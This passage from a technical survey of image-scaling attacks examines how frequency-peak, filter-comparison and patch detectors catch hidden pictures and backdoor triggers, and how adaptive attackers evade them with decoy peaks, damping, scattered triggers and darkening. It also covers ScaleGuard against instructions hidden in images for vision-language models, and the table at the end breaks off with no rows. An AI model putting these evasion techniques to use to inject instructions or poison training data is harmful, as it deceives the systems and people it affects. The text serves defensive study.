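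They did not test the argument with an attack, although they did build adaptive attacks on their own frequency detectors. For the MSE, a short calculation supports it. Let R(X, Y) be the square root of the MSE between two images, which is their typical difference per pixel. Like any distance, it obeys

R(S, A′) ≤ R(S, A) + R(A, A′)

Here A′ is the enlarged target, assuming the attack hits its target exactly. A has to stay close to the source S to fool people and close to A′ to fool the detector. If the attacker wants a PSNR of 25 dB, R(S, A) can be at most about 14 levels. The threshold of 1,715 limits R(A, A′) to about 41. The source and the enlarged target can then differ by at most about 56 levels, however the attacker distributes the changes. The random pairs of photographs in the 2020 tests of area scaling typically differed by about 95.

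The calculation limits the attacker's choice of images but does not rule out every attack. In the 2020 study's search for sources that already resembled their targets, the best pairs differed by only about 40 levels, so some might pass. The attacker can also blend the target into the source or restrict it to a small area, and the overlay and trigger tests show that both work against this detector without further adaptation. An adversarial perturbation, which changes each pixel by only a few levels, would add less to the MSE than ordinary blurring does.

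## Detection from predicted frequency peaks

A small trigger or a faint target changes too little of an image to stand out in a whole-image comparison. But the attacker still has to place it on the sampled pixels, which form a regular grid whose spacing the defender can calculate in advance. In 2023 Quiring and colleagues built two detectors that use this predictable spacing. Like the peak count in *Decamouflage*, both examine the image's frequency spectrum, but they check only the places where a scaling attack should produce a peak.

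### Reading a magnitude spectrum

One can picture each wave in a Fourier transform as soft stripes of light and dark. Each wave has a direction, a strength, a number of repetitions and a phase, which fixes where its stripes begin. The magnitude spectrum shows the strengths but not the phases, and it has as many points as the image has pixels.

The centre point represents the wave with no repetitions, which is the image's average brightness. A point ten steps to the right represents stripes that repeat ten times across the width. In the 896×896 grey image, the finest stripes alternate from one pixel to the next, so they repeat 448 times and lie at the edge of the spectrum. Photographs consist mostly of broad areas of similar brightness, so their spectra are bright in the middle and fade outwards. The detectors use the logarithms of the strengths, as the peak count does.

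When an attacker alters thousands of scattered pixels, each change may be barely visible. But if the pixels are evenly spaced, the changes add up at a few frequencies.

### Why a grid of pixels produces peaks

One row of the grey example has 896 pixels, with a black dot at every fourth one. The transform measures the wave that repeats k times across the row by multiplying each pixel by the wave's value there and adding the products. The wave advances by 4k/896, or k/224, of a cycle from one dot to the next.

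If k is 224, the wave completes exactly one cycle between dots, so every dot falls at the same point in the cycle and all 224 contributions add up. The same happens at 448, where the wave completes two cycles between dots. If k is 100, the dots fall at points spread evenly around the cycle, and their contributions cancel. The row's spectrum therefore has peaks at multiples of 224 and is zero between them.

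The spacing between frequency peaks equals the width of the scaled image in pixels. The attacker places one dot for each output pixel, so the pattern repeats that many times across the large image.

In a real attack the dots differ, since each has to take the value of a different target pixel. Let d be the small image obtained by subtracting the normally scaled source from the target. Waves whose numbers of repetitions differ by 224 have identical values at every dot, so the planted pixels contribute equally to both. With nearest-neighbour scaling, the spectrum of the planted pixels therefore consists of copies of d's spectrum, one around each multiple of 224. The difference between two photographs usually varies mostly over broad areas, so each copy is brightest near its middle and looks like a peak with a halo.

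### The peak formula

Quiring and colleagues derive the positions from a simplified image that has the value 0 on the grid and 1 elsewhere. They borrowed this model from research on the faint block edges that JPEG compression leaves every eight pixels, and replaced the eight with the scaling ratio. For a large image of m×n pixels that shrinks to m′×n′, with the middle of the spectrum at (cₘ, cₙ), the peaks lie at

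(u, v) = (cₘ + k₁·m′, cₙ + k₂·n′)

where k₁ and k₂ are whole numbers with −βₘ/2 ≤ k₁ < βₘ/2 and −βₙ/2 ≤ k₂ < βₙ/2. Here βₘ and βₙ are the scaling ratios along the two axes, and the limits keep the positions inside the spectrum.

In the grey example both ratios are 4, so k₁ and k₂ can each be −2, −1, 0 or 1. The offsets from the centre along each axis are therefore −448, −224, 0 and 224, which gives 4·4 = 16 combinations, or 15 positions excluding the centre itself. An offset of +448 is not counted separately because, in a spectrum 896 points wide, it represents the same wave as −448.

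Bilinear and bicubic scaling make the attacker change several pixels at each step, but these groups of pixels still repeat on the same grid, so the formula holds. Some of the predicted peaks may be missing, though. If the attacker changes two neighbouring pixels equally along each axis, the changes fall on opposite halves of the finest stripes and cancel at that frequency. In the grey example, this would remove the seven peaks with an offset of −448 along either axis and leave eight.

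When the ratio is not a whole number, the grid is slightly uneven. Shrinking 1,000 pixels to 224 gives a ratio of about 4.46, so the sampled pixels are four or five pixels apart. This adds weaker peaks between the main ones, but the main peaks stay where the formula predicts.

The formula contains the output size but not the scaling algorithm, so a defender does not need to know which algorithm the attacker targeted. But an attack built for 299×299 pixels has its peaks at multiples of 299, and a check for multiples of 224 would miss them. Someone who scans a public image collection has to repeat the check for each common input size, and each repetition adds false alarms.

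The formula also depends on the attacker planting pixels on the sampling grid. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* by generating the whole image from scratch.

### Peak spectrum and peak distance

The first detector, peak spectrum, measures how strong the spectrum is at the predicted positions. It draws a small square window around each position, leaving out the centre of the spectrum, which is bright in any image. It then averages the values in the windows and computes the percentage of values in the whole spectrum that are below this average. A high percentage indicates an attack. Quiring and colleagues tried different window sizes on a separate set of images and chose a window that extends five points in each direction from the predicted position.

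In the grey example, only 16 of the spectrum's 802,816 points are nonzero, and the windows contain 15 of them. The average across the windows is low because each window is mostly zeros, but it is still higher than the 802,800 zero points, which make up 99.998% of the spectrum. In a harmless photograph, most windows lie far from the centre of the spectrum, where it is weak, so the average ranks much lower.

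Peak distance, the second detector, uses only the location of the peaks. It divides the spectrum into one section for each predicted position, discards the central section, and finds the strongest point in each of the others. It then measures the distance from each of these points to its predicted position and averages the distances. A small average indicates an attack.

The grey image scores exactly 0. If the strongest point lay at random in each 224×224 section, the average distance would be about 86 steps. In a photograph, the distance should often be larger, because the spectrum fades outwards from its centre and the strongest point in a section tends to lie on the side nearest that centre.

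Both detectors tolerate natural peaks better than a simple count does, because a patterned object produces peaks at multiples of the output size only by coincidence. *DE-FIVE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes ways to detect malicious images aimed at vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. One of its measures ignores the positions of peaks and divides the total energy at high frequencies by the energy at low ones. It works without knowledge of the output size, but a planted grid and a finely textured carpet can give the same ratio.

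JPEG block edges are a harder case. In a photograph 896 pixels wide, they produce peaks at multiples of 112, and every second peak coincides with a predicted position. In a photograph 1,792 pixels wide, where the ratio is 8, every peak does. The 2023 test deliberately varied the ratios, so it provides little evidence of how well detection would work in a system that receives heavily compressed photographs of one such size.

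### Results against the standard attack

Quiring and colleagues included both detectors in their common test of 2023, with thresholds set for 1% false alarms. These are the accuracies, averaged over the seven combinations of algorithm and library:

| Change to the scaled image | Peak spectrum | Peak distance |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image replaced | 99.9% | 100% |
| Target blended in at 30% opacity | 99.7% | 99.7% |
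| Black box, 225 pixels | 89.8% | 81.0% |
| Black circle, 305 pixels | 93.0% | 87.8% |
| Rainbow-coloured box | 78.8% | 68.4% |

When the whole image was replaced, neither detector raised a false alarm. But the test half contained only about 290 harmless photographs, and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless photographs on average would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. An owner who scans millions of images could not assume that the false-alarm rate is zero.

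Blending in the target at 30% opacity defeated most of the older detectors but barely helped the attacker evade the peak detectors. Each planted change is 30% as large, so the peaks fall to 30% of their original strength, while the mean squared error falls to 9%. The peak detectors also only need to find a signal at a few frequencies where photographs usually have little energy.

### Triggers and their fillings

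Small triggers are harder to detect. Peak spectrum caught about 81% of the images with a black box, based on its accuracy of 89.8% and allowing for false alarms. Peak distance caught about 63%, while the older detectors caught almost none.

The strength at a predicted position is the sum of the pixel changes, so if every planted pixel changes by the same amount, the box's peaks are 223 times weaker than those of an attack on the whole image. They would still stand out on a plain grey source, but in a photograph, fine detail such as grass or hair can obscure them. A dark trigger in a dark corner should be even harder to detect, because the attacker barely has to change the pixels.

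The trigger's position does not affect the peaks. Moving a box to the opposite corner changes only the phases of the waves, which the magnitude spectrum does not include. The circle was easier to detect than the box mainly because it was larger. When Quiring and colleagues shrank it, its detection rate fell to about that of the box. They attribute the poor result for the rainbow to its mixed colours, which produce weaker peaks. Some of its pixels must become brighter and others darker, and these changes partly cancel when summed.

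Detection was more accurate when the scaling algorithm used a wider kernel. In the black-box test with TensorFlow, peak spectrum was 84.8% accurate with nearest-neighbour scaling, 94.4% with bilinear and 93.5% with bicubic. Peak distance was 78.0%, 84.0% and 85.0% accurate, respectively. Attacks on wider kernels alter more pixels, which strengthens the signal, as it does for the minimum filter.

Quiring and colleagues also calibrated the detectors on one trigger and tested them on another. The peak spectrum detector's accuracy on the black box stayed between 89.7% and 89.8%, whichever trigger they used for calibration. They attribute this to the fixed peak positions. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the threshold comes from the false-alarm rate on harmless images, so the calibration trigger can affect only the other settings, such as the window size.

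### Hiding the peaks

An attacker who knows about the detectors can compute the same peak positions. For each of the two detectors, Quiring and colleagues tested an attack that edits the spectrum of an ordinary attack image.

The attack on the peak spectrum detector damped the waves in the detector's windows to a fraction of their strength. The attack on the peak distance detector left the real peaks in place and added a stronger decoy elsewhere in each section, so the detector measured the distance to the wrong point. The tests used three decoy strengths, from 1/75 to 1/25 of the strongest value in the spectrum.

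They then checked whether the edited image still worked as an attack. For global modifications, it worked if VGG19's top five predictions matched those for the ordinary attack image. For local modifications, they trained VGG19 further on 350 images with the black box and 2,000 harmless ones, then counted how often it predicted the chosen class for the remaining 235. They repeated the training for every version of the attack, so the model always learned from edited images.

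### Why accuracy bottoms out near 33%

The lowest accuracies in these tests, about 33%, match the score of a detector that never raises an alarm. Such a detector would score 50%, the same as guessing, only if half of the images were harmless. Quiring and colleagues do not state the mix for the adaptive tests, but 33.37% is 293/878, which is what this detector would score on all 585 attack images and the 293 harmless images in the test half of the harmless set.

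Two other figures are consistent with this mix. Several of the local tests ended at 33.03% (290/878), which corresponds to missing every attack and raising three false alarms. Peak spectrum's accuracy on unedited triggers was 87.1% here, compared with 89.8% in the static test, as expected with a larger proportion of attack images.

Quiring and colleagues note that when the attacker removes the waves in the windows completely, the defender could invert the threshold and raise accuracy from 33.37% to 66.63%. Flagging every image would give the same accuracy, because 585 of the 878 test images are attacks. A second threshold might do better by flagging images whose windows are unnaturally empty, but an attacker could respond by damping the peaks only to the level of an ordinary photograph.

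If this mix is right, the share of attacks caught can be calculated from the accuracy. The tables list both, along with the attacker's success and the PSNR between the edited image and the source. Rows with damping show results for peak spectrum, and rows with decoys show results for peak distance. The first row shows peak spectrum's result on unedited attack images.

Global modification:

| Edit to the spectrum | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Attack success | PSNR |
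|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 23.5 dB |
| Damped to 60% | 98.1% | 97% | 97.4% | 21.0 dB |
| Damped to 40% | 92.1% | 88% | 92.0% | 19.3 dB |
| Damped to 20% | 63.1% | 45% | 83.7% | 18.0 dB |
| Removed | 33.4% | 0% | 72.6% | 17.0 dB |
| Weak decoys | 61.9% | 43% | 99.3% | 19.4 dB |
| Medium decoys | 50.3% | 25% | 97.7% | 18.2 dB |
| Strong decoys | 37.6% | 6% | 90.1% | 16.2 dB |

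Local modification:

| Edit to the spectrum | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Attack success | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 81% | 77.6% | 43.7 dB |
| Damped to 60% | 75.1% | 63% | 77.3% | 38.6 dB |
| Damped to 40% | 64.6% | 47% | 77.4% | 36.3 dB |
| Damped to 20% | 48.5% | 23% | 77.4% | 34.4 dB |
| Removed | 33.1% | 0% | 77.5% | 32.8 dB |
| Weak decoys | 33.0% | 0% | 82.7% | 22.8 dB |
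| Medium decoys | 33.0% | 0% | 84.5% | 20.5 dB |
| Strong decoys | 33.0% | 0% | 88.6% | 17.3 dB |

Peak distance, which had been perfect against the static attacker, thus missed every trigger and more than half of the global attacks with the weakest decoys. The attack takes little effort because the detector uses only the strongest point in each section, so one stronger point anywhere else misleads it.

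### What damping costs the attacker

Damping the peaks weakens the attack more in the global case, because the peaks carry part of the hidden picture. At a ratio of 4 with nearest-neighbour scaling, each wave in the scaled image is the average of 16 waves in the large one, one near the centre of the spectrum and one near each of the 15 predicted positions. In an ordinary attack, all 16 contribute equally to the change from source to target. If the attacker damps the 15 waves near the predicted positions to 20%, only (1 + 15 · 0.2)/16, or a quarter, of the change remains.

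This affects only the waves inside the windows, which make up the broadest areas of light and dark. The scaled image therefore keeps the target's finer detail, while its overall tones move three quarters of the way back to the source's. That fits the paper's description of the scaled images as a mixture of the two pictures. An attacker could compensate by strengthening the waves near the centre, but this would change the broad tones that a person sees at full size. A target with the same broad tones as the source would need less compensation, so being free to choose the images helps the attacker here too.

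A trigger loses much less when the attacker damps the peaks. The sharp edges of a box 15 pixels wide spread its energy over many frequencies, and about 60% of that energy lies outside the windows. The model also learns from the damped version, so a consistent pattern in that corner is enough. The success rate stayed at about 77% however strongly the attacker damped the peaks.

The success rate for triggers rose with decoy strength. The decoy waves may survive scaling and give the model a second pattern to learn. In that case, part of the measured success would come from the decoys, and a real sticker shaped like the original trigger might work less than 88.6% of the time.

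Quiring and colleagues tested each attack only against the detector it was designed for. Decoys outside the windows should have little effect on peak spectrum, so a defender who runs both detectors would force the attacker to damp peaks and add them at the same time. However, the attacks only edit a finished image, and an attacker who took the detector into account while computing the attack might find a better compromise. In their conference presentation, Quiring and colleagues call frequency detection "vulnerable" to adaptive attackers and recommend an ensemble of different methods.

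### Would the edited images pass as unaltered?

The global attack images with useful levels of damping or decoys have a PSNR of 18 to 19.4 dB, compared with 23.5 dB for the ordinary attack images. Both fall between the marks that Quiring and colleagues used in 2020, which were 15 dB for a failed attack and 25 dB for a strong match. The typical change per pixel rises from 17 levels before the editing to 27 levels at 19.4 dB and 32 levels at 18 dB.

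The main visible effect in the published examples is a loss of brightness and contrast, which lowers PSNR sharply. These low values are therefore less serious than they would be if the change were noise or a ghost of the target. Darkening a whole photograph evenly by 27 levels, for example, gives a PSNR of 19.5 dB but leaves an ordinary, slightly dim picture. Quiring and colleagues say that decoys leave the content intact even at the highest strength, and they consider both of the attacker's goals met with weak and medium decoys.

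Neither attack changes the centre of the spectrum, which holds the average brightness, so the darkening probably arises afterwards, when a program brings pixel values outside the range 0 to 255 back into it. If so, a more careful attacker could reduce the darkening or perhaps avoid it.

Unwarned viewers are also poor at noticing even ordinary scaling attacks. In *Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (2024), three of seven images were attack images, but only 2 of 78 participants remarked on the attack unprompted. After an explanation, participants still missed many of the altered images and suspected many clean ones. None of these images had an edited spectrum, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about decoys or damping.

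On this evidence, a global attack image with weak decoys at 19.4 dB would probably pass a quick look by someone who has never seen the source, but it would not pass a comparison with the original. Damping to 20% is a worse option for the attacker, at 18 dB, because small values visibly degrade the image in the global case and also degrade the hidden picture. The damped trigger images are the most worrying for a defender because, at 34.4 dB, they are well above the threshold for a strong match, and peak spectrum detects fewer than a quarter of them.

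### JPEG compression

An attacker might hope to remove the peaks without any knowledge of the detectors, simply by saving the image as a JPEG. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and planted pixels are fine detail. Quiring and colleagues compressed their attack images at quality levels from 90 down to 50 and measured accuracy and attack success again:

| JPEG quality | Global: peak spectrum | Global: peak distance | Global: attack success | Local: peak spectrum | Local: peak distance | Local: attack success |
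|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 99.8% | 99.95% | 84.6% | 84.8% | 72.2% | 77.0% |
| 70 | 99.4% | 99.95% | 47.2% | 77.4% | 64.1% | 75.3% |
| 50 | 96.1% | 99.2% | 24.3% | 70.9% | 58.1% | 74.0% |

For global modifications, compression removes the hidden picture long before it removes the frequency peaks. At quality 50, three quarters of the attacks no longer worked, but both detectors still found almost all of them. A website that recompresses uploads before scaling them would therefore stop many global attacks without intending to, and could still identify who sent them.

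Triggers survive compression much better. Their peaks are weaker to begin with, and the model can learn the compressed trigger almost as well as the original. Quiring and colleagues write that peak spectrum can still detect more than 70% at strong compression, but that figure is the accuracy on a set in which a third of the images are apparently harmless. On that mix, peak spectrum caught about 57% of the triggers at quality 50, and peak distance caught about 38%.

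## Detection by comparing an image with its cleaned copy

An attacker who hides the frequency peaks must still plant pixels in the image, and these usually differ from the pixels around them. The median and random filters remove this difference, and in 2023 Quiring and colleagues built a detector from them called the clean filter. It runs one of the two filters on the suspect image, then compares the image with its cleaned copy using PSNR or SSIM. Low similarity indicates an attack.

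In the grey example at β = 4, the median filter turns all 50,176 black dots grey. This changes one pixel in 16 by 200 levels, so the PSNR between A and A′ is 14.2 dB. Plain grey without the dots doesn't change at all. A harmless photograph changes a little, because the filter overwrites one pixel in 16 and few pixels exactly equal the median of their surroundings. If each overwritten pixel changes by 10 levels, the PSNR is about 40 dB.

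As with the filters themselves, the defender has to know the scaling algorithm and the output size. But the system can use the same computation for both detection and prevention, by raising an alarm and still passing the cleaned copy to the model.

### Replaced and blended images

Quiring and colleagues included four versions of the clean filter in their common test. These are the average accuracies:

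| Filter and measure | Whole image replaced | Target blended in at 30% | Black box, 225 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, SSIM | 99.8% | 93.5% | 50.2% |
| Random, SSIM | 98.5% | 78.3% | 50.0% |
| Median, PSNR | 94.3% | 60% or less | 49.8% |
| Random, PSNR | 81.5% | 60% or less | 49.7% |

SSIM probably does better than PSNR because it accounts for local contrast. A wrong pixel in grass lowers the SSIM score less than the same error in a clear sky, whereas PSNR counts both equally. Harmless photographs full of fine texture therefore look more suspicious under PSNR than under SSIM.

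The random filter with PSNR also loses the most accuracy with wide kernels. In TensorFlow, its accuracy fell from 88.1% with nearest-neighbour scaling to 71.3% with bicubic, while the median filter with SSIM stayed above 99.6% throughout. Quiring and colleagues attribute such drops to the filter having to reconstruct more pixels, which lowers the quality of the copy.

Blending makes the attack harder to detect for any method that compares pixels. At 30% opacity, the black dots in the grey example rise to a pixel value of 140, and the PSNR between A and A′ rises from 14.2 to 24.6 dB. The best version of the comparison method still caught about 87% of the blended attacks, assuming its false-alarm rate stayed the same. The frequency detectors caught nearly all of them.

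### Searching for a trigger patch by patch

A small trigger barely affects a comparison of whole images. If the attacker hides the 225-pixel black box in the grey image, the filter changes 225 of 802,816 pixels, and the PSNR is 37.6 dB. A harmless photograph gets the same score if the filter changes its sampled pixels by about 13 levels each. Quiring and colleagues therefore tried two methods that divide the image into patches and look for one that differs from the rest.

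The patch-clean filter works on scaled images. It shrinks A directly to get D, and shrinks the median-filtered copy to get D′. It blurs D slightly, because the median filter has already softened D′, and then slides a window 44 pixels wide over both images in steps of 11. Each position i gives a PSNR value vᵢ, and the detection score is

|mean(vᵢ) − min(vᵢ)|

The black box gives a PSNR of 25.6 dB across the whole scaled grey image and, ignoring the blur, 11.5 dB in a patch that contains the entire box. If the patches of an ordinary photograph average 35 dB, a box that causes a similar drop produces a score of about 23.

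Quiring and colleagues also tried k-means segmentation and selective search to choose patches that follow the picture's content. K-means segmentation often missed the trigger, and selective search proposed so many regions that false alarms increased.

The targeted patch-clean filter works on the full-size images but looks only at the sampled pixels, which are a minority even within a patch. For each patch it lists the absolute differences between A and A′ at those pixels. It then takes the 0.6 quantile qᵢ, the value that 60% of the differences do not exceed. The score, as Quiring and colleagues define it, is

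|max(qᵢ) − mean(qᵢ)|

The quantile prevents false alarms from an edge or a few stray pixels, because it is high only if roughly 40% of a patch's sampled pixels change strongly. The patches are 22 pixels wide, so at β = 4 with nearest-neighbour scaling each contains about 30 sampled pixels. In the full-size image, the black box's planted pixels cover an area about 60 pixels wide. Some patches lie entirely inside this area and have a quantile of 200, while nearly all the others have a quantile of 0, so the score is close to 200.

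### How many triggers the patches find

On the black box, the targeted version was 76.4% accurate and the patch-clean filter 75.7%. The introduction to the 2023 paper describes this as detecting "at least three out of four attacks", but these accuracies also count harmless images, which make up half the set. Allowing for false alarms, the two methods caught only about 54% and 53% of the triggers, compared with 81% for peak spectrum.

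The averages hide a large dependence on the scaling algorithm:

| Scaling algorithm | Targeted patch-clean filter | Patch-clean filter | Peak spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour, OpenCV or TensorFlow | 86.2% | 80.2% | 84.8% |
| Bilinear, OpenCV | 76.8% | 74.6% | 93.0% |
| Bilinear, TensorFlow | 80.7% | 74.6% | 94.4% |
| Bicubic, OpenCV | 56.5% | 74.2% | 93.5% |
| Bicubic, TensorFlow | 62.0% | 66.6% | 93.5% |

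The targeted version is slightly better than peak spectrum with nearest-neighbour scaling, but little better than guessing with bicubic scaling. Quiring and colleagues again attribute the weak bicubic result to the number of reconstructed pixels. The 0.6 quantile may also contribute. A bicubic kernel reads 16 pixels but can put nearly all the positive weight on the middle four. Because an attacker changes pixels in proportion to their weight, only about a quarter of the sampled pixels would change strongly, which is too few to move the quantile much.

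Results were mixed on other triggers. The patch-clean filter was 79.5% accurate on the black circle and 68.5% on the rainbow-coloured box, while the targeted version was 70.6% and 67.9% accurate. Calibrating either method on a different trigger made almost no difference.

Both scores compare patches with one another, so they work less well when an attack changes all of them. The patch-clean filter was 49.95% accurate when the attacker replaced the whole image, because the mean fell along with the minimum. The targeted version still reached 96.5%, presumably because two unrelated photographs differ more in some places than in others. It too would give a score of 0 if a grey image turned evenly black.

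### Combining detectors by vote

*Decamouflage* had combined its detectors by majority vote. Quiring and colleagues did the same with the best methods from their own test, choosing the members by their results on the training half. The candidates for detecting a replaced image were peak distance, peak spectrum, the clean filter (median, SSIM) and down-and-up scaling with PSNR. The candidates for detecting a trigger were the two frequency detectors and the two patch filters.

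| Attack | Detectors in the ensemble | Votes for an alarm | Accuracy | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Peak distance, clean filter | 1 | 99.98% | 100% | 0.05% |
| Global | The same and peak spectrum | 2 | 99.98% | 99.95% | 0% |
| Global | All four | 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Global | All four | 1 | 99.7% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Local | Peak spectrum, targeted patch-clean filter | 1 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 2.0% |
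| Local | The same and peak distance | 2 | 84.8% | 69.7% | 0% |
| Local | All four | 2 | 86.4% | 72.7% | 0% |
| Local | All four | 1 | 91.1% | 87.1% | 4.9% |

The paper describes a majority vote but does not explain how ties are decided. Its results imply that two votes out of four are enough, because on triggers the four-detector vote caught more attacks than the three-detector vote, which could not happen if four detectors needed three votes.

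For triggers, the individual detectors' false-alarm rates of 1.07%, 1.17%, 0.93% and 1.71% add up to exactly the 4.88% in the last row, so no two detectors flagged the same harmless photograph in the test. Requiring a second vote therefore removed every false alarm. An owner scanning a large collection, where almost every image is harmless, may well prefer avoiding false alarms to a higher detection rate.

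Against a static attacker, the ensembles add little accuracy. Peak distance alone was perfect on replaced images. On triggers, peak spectrum alone reaches 91.8% accuracy if the defender accepts 1.85% false alarms, compared with 92.0% for the pair. If the two detectors missed images independently, the pair would have caught more than 90% of the triggers. It caught 86%, so some images, probably those with a black box in a dark corner, are hard for both detectors.

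### Evading both kinds of detector at once

The better reason to use an ensemble is that an adaptive attacker has to evade all four detectors at once. For a replaced image, that means weakening the predicted frequency peaks, keeping the strongest point of each section away from its predicted position, making the sampled pixels match their neighbours, and making the image resemble a copy of itself that has been shrunk and then enlarged.

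The grey example shows how these tasks conflict. Damping the 15 peaks to 20% of their strength raises the dots from 0 to 150 and lowers the grey around them from 200 to 190. The median filter then changes each dot by 40 instead of 200, so damping also helps the attacker against the clean filter. But the scaled image is now a uniform grey of 150 instead of black. If the attacker removes the peaks entirely, every pixel becomes 187.5 and the hidden image is lost. In a photograph, the clean filter can still respond to the finer detail that survives the damping.

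The voting rule matters more here than in the static test. An attacker who evades both frequency detectors also defeats the vote of three on replaced images, because the clean filter has only one vote. The vote of four would still raise an alarm through the clean filter and down-and-up scaling. For triggers, only the patch filters remain against this attacker, and they caught little more than half of the attacks in the static test. If an alarm needs both of them, the detection rate can't exceed the weaker filter's. Quiring and colleagues did not run their adaptive attacks against any ensemble.

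### Robust by design?

According to the abstract of the 2023 paper, defenders can reliably detect attacks on the whole image "even under an adaptive adversary". For the clean filter, this claim rests on the argument that an attacker who evades the detector with an image that filtering hardly changes has also defeated the filter, because the model receives nearly the same picture with or without it. The 2020 experiments showed that defeating the filter usually takes visible changes to about 40% of each window.

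The argument is sound when the target differs strongly from the source. It is weaker near the threshold, because the detector has to tolerate whatever change the filter causes in harmless photographs. An attacker can use that margin by choosing a fainter target or a source that resembles it. The standard attack at 30% opacity got past the best version about one time in eight without any adaptation, and nobody has measured how often an attack designed around the threshold would succeed. Quiring and colleagues also left out the adversarial perturbations of Gao and colleagues, arguing that these depend on the model under attack.

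Quiring and colleagues acknowledge that the patches have a weakness the filters don't, because an attacker could spread a trigger over several patches. They did not test this because it would require a new kind of backdoor.

A short calculation suggests that both scores would fail if the attacker scattered the box's 225 black pixels evenly over the scaled grey image. Each patch of the patch-clean filter would then contain about nine of them, so all patches would have nearly the same PSNR and the minimum would be close to the mean. In the targeted version, a patch at β = 4 would contain at most one or two changed pixels among about 30, so the 0.6 quantile would stay at 0. The model would have to learn a pattern of scattered dots, which would be hard to reproduce with a sticker on a road sign, but neither difficulty protects a system that receives digital images.

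The patch-clean filter has a second weakness because its score also falls when the mean does. If the attacker keeps the box together and darkens all other sampled pixels by 14 levels, the ordinary patches drop from 35 dB to about 25 dB, and the score drops from about 23 to 14. At full size and β = 4, this darkening on its own has a PSNR of 37 dB, so few people would notice it.

Frequency detectors would help against both tricks. The scattered dots still lie on the sampling grid, so their peaks at the exact predicted positions are as strong as the box's. The darkening makes those peaks about 16 times stronger, and an attacker who weakened them would undo the darkening. This is stronger evidence for an ensemble than the static results are, though it is only a calculation on a grey image.

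### Detectors published since 2023

Few detectors aimed specifically at scaling seem to have followed. The clearest example is ScaleGuard, which Zhao and colleagues built in 2026 to detect their own attack on vision-language models. In that attack, a generator draws an instruction into a textured scene so that a model reads it only after the image shrinks from 512×512 pixels to 64×64.

ScaleGuard compares the text a model can read in differently scaled copies of an image, not their pixels. It collects text from one copy at 512 pixels and from nine smaller ones, made at widths of 256, 128 and 64 pixels with area, bicubic and Lanczos scaling. It rejects the image if the small copies consistently contain text that the large one lacks. Zhao and colleagues set its two thresholds, for the number of votes and the similarity of the texts, using 30 attack images and 30 harmless ones.

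ScaleGuard rejected 28 of 70 further attack images, and the attack's success rate fell from 61.4% to 24.3%. It rejected none of 70 harmless images, though a detector with a 4% false-alarm rate would also reject none about one time in 17.

Zhao and colleagues then gave the attacker access to the finished detector. They took eight successful images that had evaded it, trained the generator on them for one short round, and tested 40 new images. ScaleGuard rejected 27.5% of the attacks, down from 40%. Without any defence, the adapted attack succeeded 42.5% of the time, less often than before, and ScaleGuard reduced this to 15%. It therefore stopped about 65% of the attacks that would have worked, compared with 60% before the adaptation. One round with eight examples is a weak form of adaptation, and Zhao and colleagues call for repeated attempts. ScaleGuard also needs ten views of every image,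 and it checks only for text, so it would miss an attack that changes a sheep into a wolf.

Zhong and colleagues' *DE-FIVE* pairs a frequency score with an independent detector, much as the 2023 ensembles do. This second detector masks random parts of the image several times, measures how the model's internal representation shifts, and compares the shift with the average for a few known malicious images.

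Neither system trains a classifier to recognise attacks, and there still seems to be no trained detector for planted pixels that has been tested against an adaptive attacker. Attackers have started to plan for detectors. *CAA Toward Camouflaged and Transferable Adversarial Examples* describes perturbations that stay dormant until scaling or JPEG compression activates them, with a second perturbation added to deceive detection models.

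## Attacks that hide a small adversarial perturbation

The defences covered so far aim to stop an attacker who hides a picture, a trigger or a faint blend. In 2022 Gao and colleagues tested several of them against an attacker who hides only a small adversarial perturbation. This is enough because the attacker wants the model to misclassify a photograph of a cat and accepts any wrong answer. After scaling, the model still receives a picture of a cat, with changes that a person would hardly notice.

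A perturbation of this kind has to suit the particular model, but the attacker in the study can't see inside the model. The attacker can only submit images to the complete system of defence, scaler and model, and read the label it returns, without a confidence score. The attacker knows the scaler and the defence because they identified both beforehand with test images.

Gao and colleagues measured a perturbation by its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. They divided this by the scaling ratio to compare images of different sizes. In their main experiment, an attack succeeded if this scaled norm was at most 1.0. For a colour image of 224×224 or 672×672 pixels, that limit is a typical change of about two thirds of one brightness level out of 255, or a PSNR of about 52 dB.

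### Steering the search towards the sampled pixels

Gao and colleagues built on existing attacks that need only the model's output labels, mainly HopSkipJump (HSJ). HSJ starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original photograph until it lies just on the wrong side of the model's decision boundary. It then adds many small random noise patterns to this image, one at a time, and checks which change the label. Averaging the results gives a rough direction that leads further past the boundary. The attack takes a step that way, moves back towards the original until it reaches the boundary again, and repeats these steps to make the perturbation smaller each time.

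If an attacker runs HSJ on a 672×672 image that the system shrinks to 224×224, most of the noise has no effect on the label but still counts towards the size of the perturbation. This is because OpenCV's bilinear scaling, which Gao and colleagues used, reads only one pixel in nine at a ratio of 3.

Their remedy, scaling-aware noise sampling, draws the random noise at 224×224 and converts it into noise for the large image. It calculates how much a slight change to each pixel of the large image would bring the scaled image closer to the wanted noise, and uses these values as the noise for the large image. This is an approximation, because an exact conversion would mean solving a scaling attack for every noise pattern, which is far too slow. For an ordinary scaler, each pixel gets noise in proportion to its kernel weight, so pixels that the scaler skips get none. In a test on 50 photographs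 of faces with 10,000 queries each, the typical perturbation was only slightly larger with the approximation (1.72) than with the exact conversion (1.68).

Suppose the model makes a mistake when the small image changes by a perturbation of norm d. With nearest-neighbour scaling, the attacker changes only the sampled pixels, so the perturbation of the large image also has norm d and a scaled norm of d/β. With area scaling, the attacker has to change all β² pixels of a block by the same amount, which gives a norm of β·d and a scaled norm of d. A vulnerable scaler can thus reduce the scaled norm the attacker needs by a factor of β, while area scaling doesn't reduce it.

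### Results with and without the median filter

The target in the main experiment was a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet. The table shows how often HSJ found a perturbation within the budget of 1.0, and how large the median perturbation was:

| Target of the attack | 10,000 queries | 15,000 queries | 20,000 queries | Median perturbation at 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
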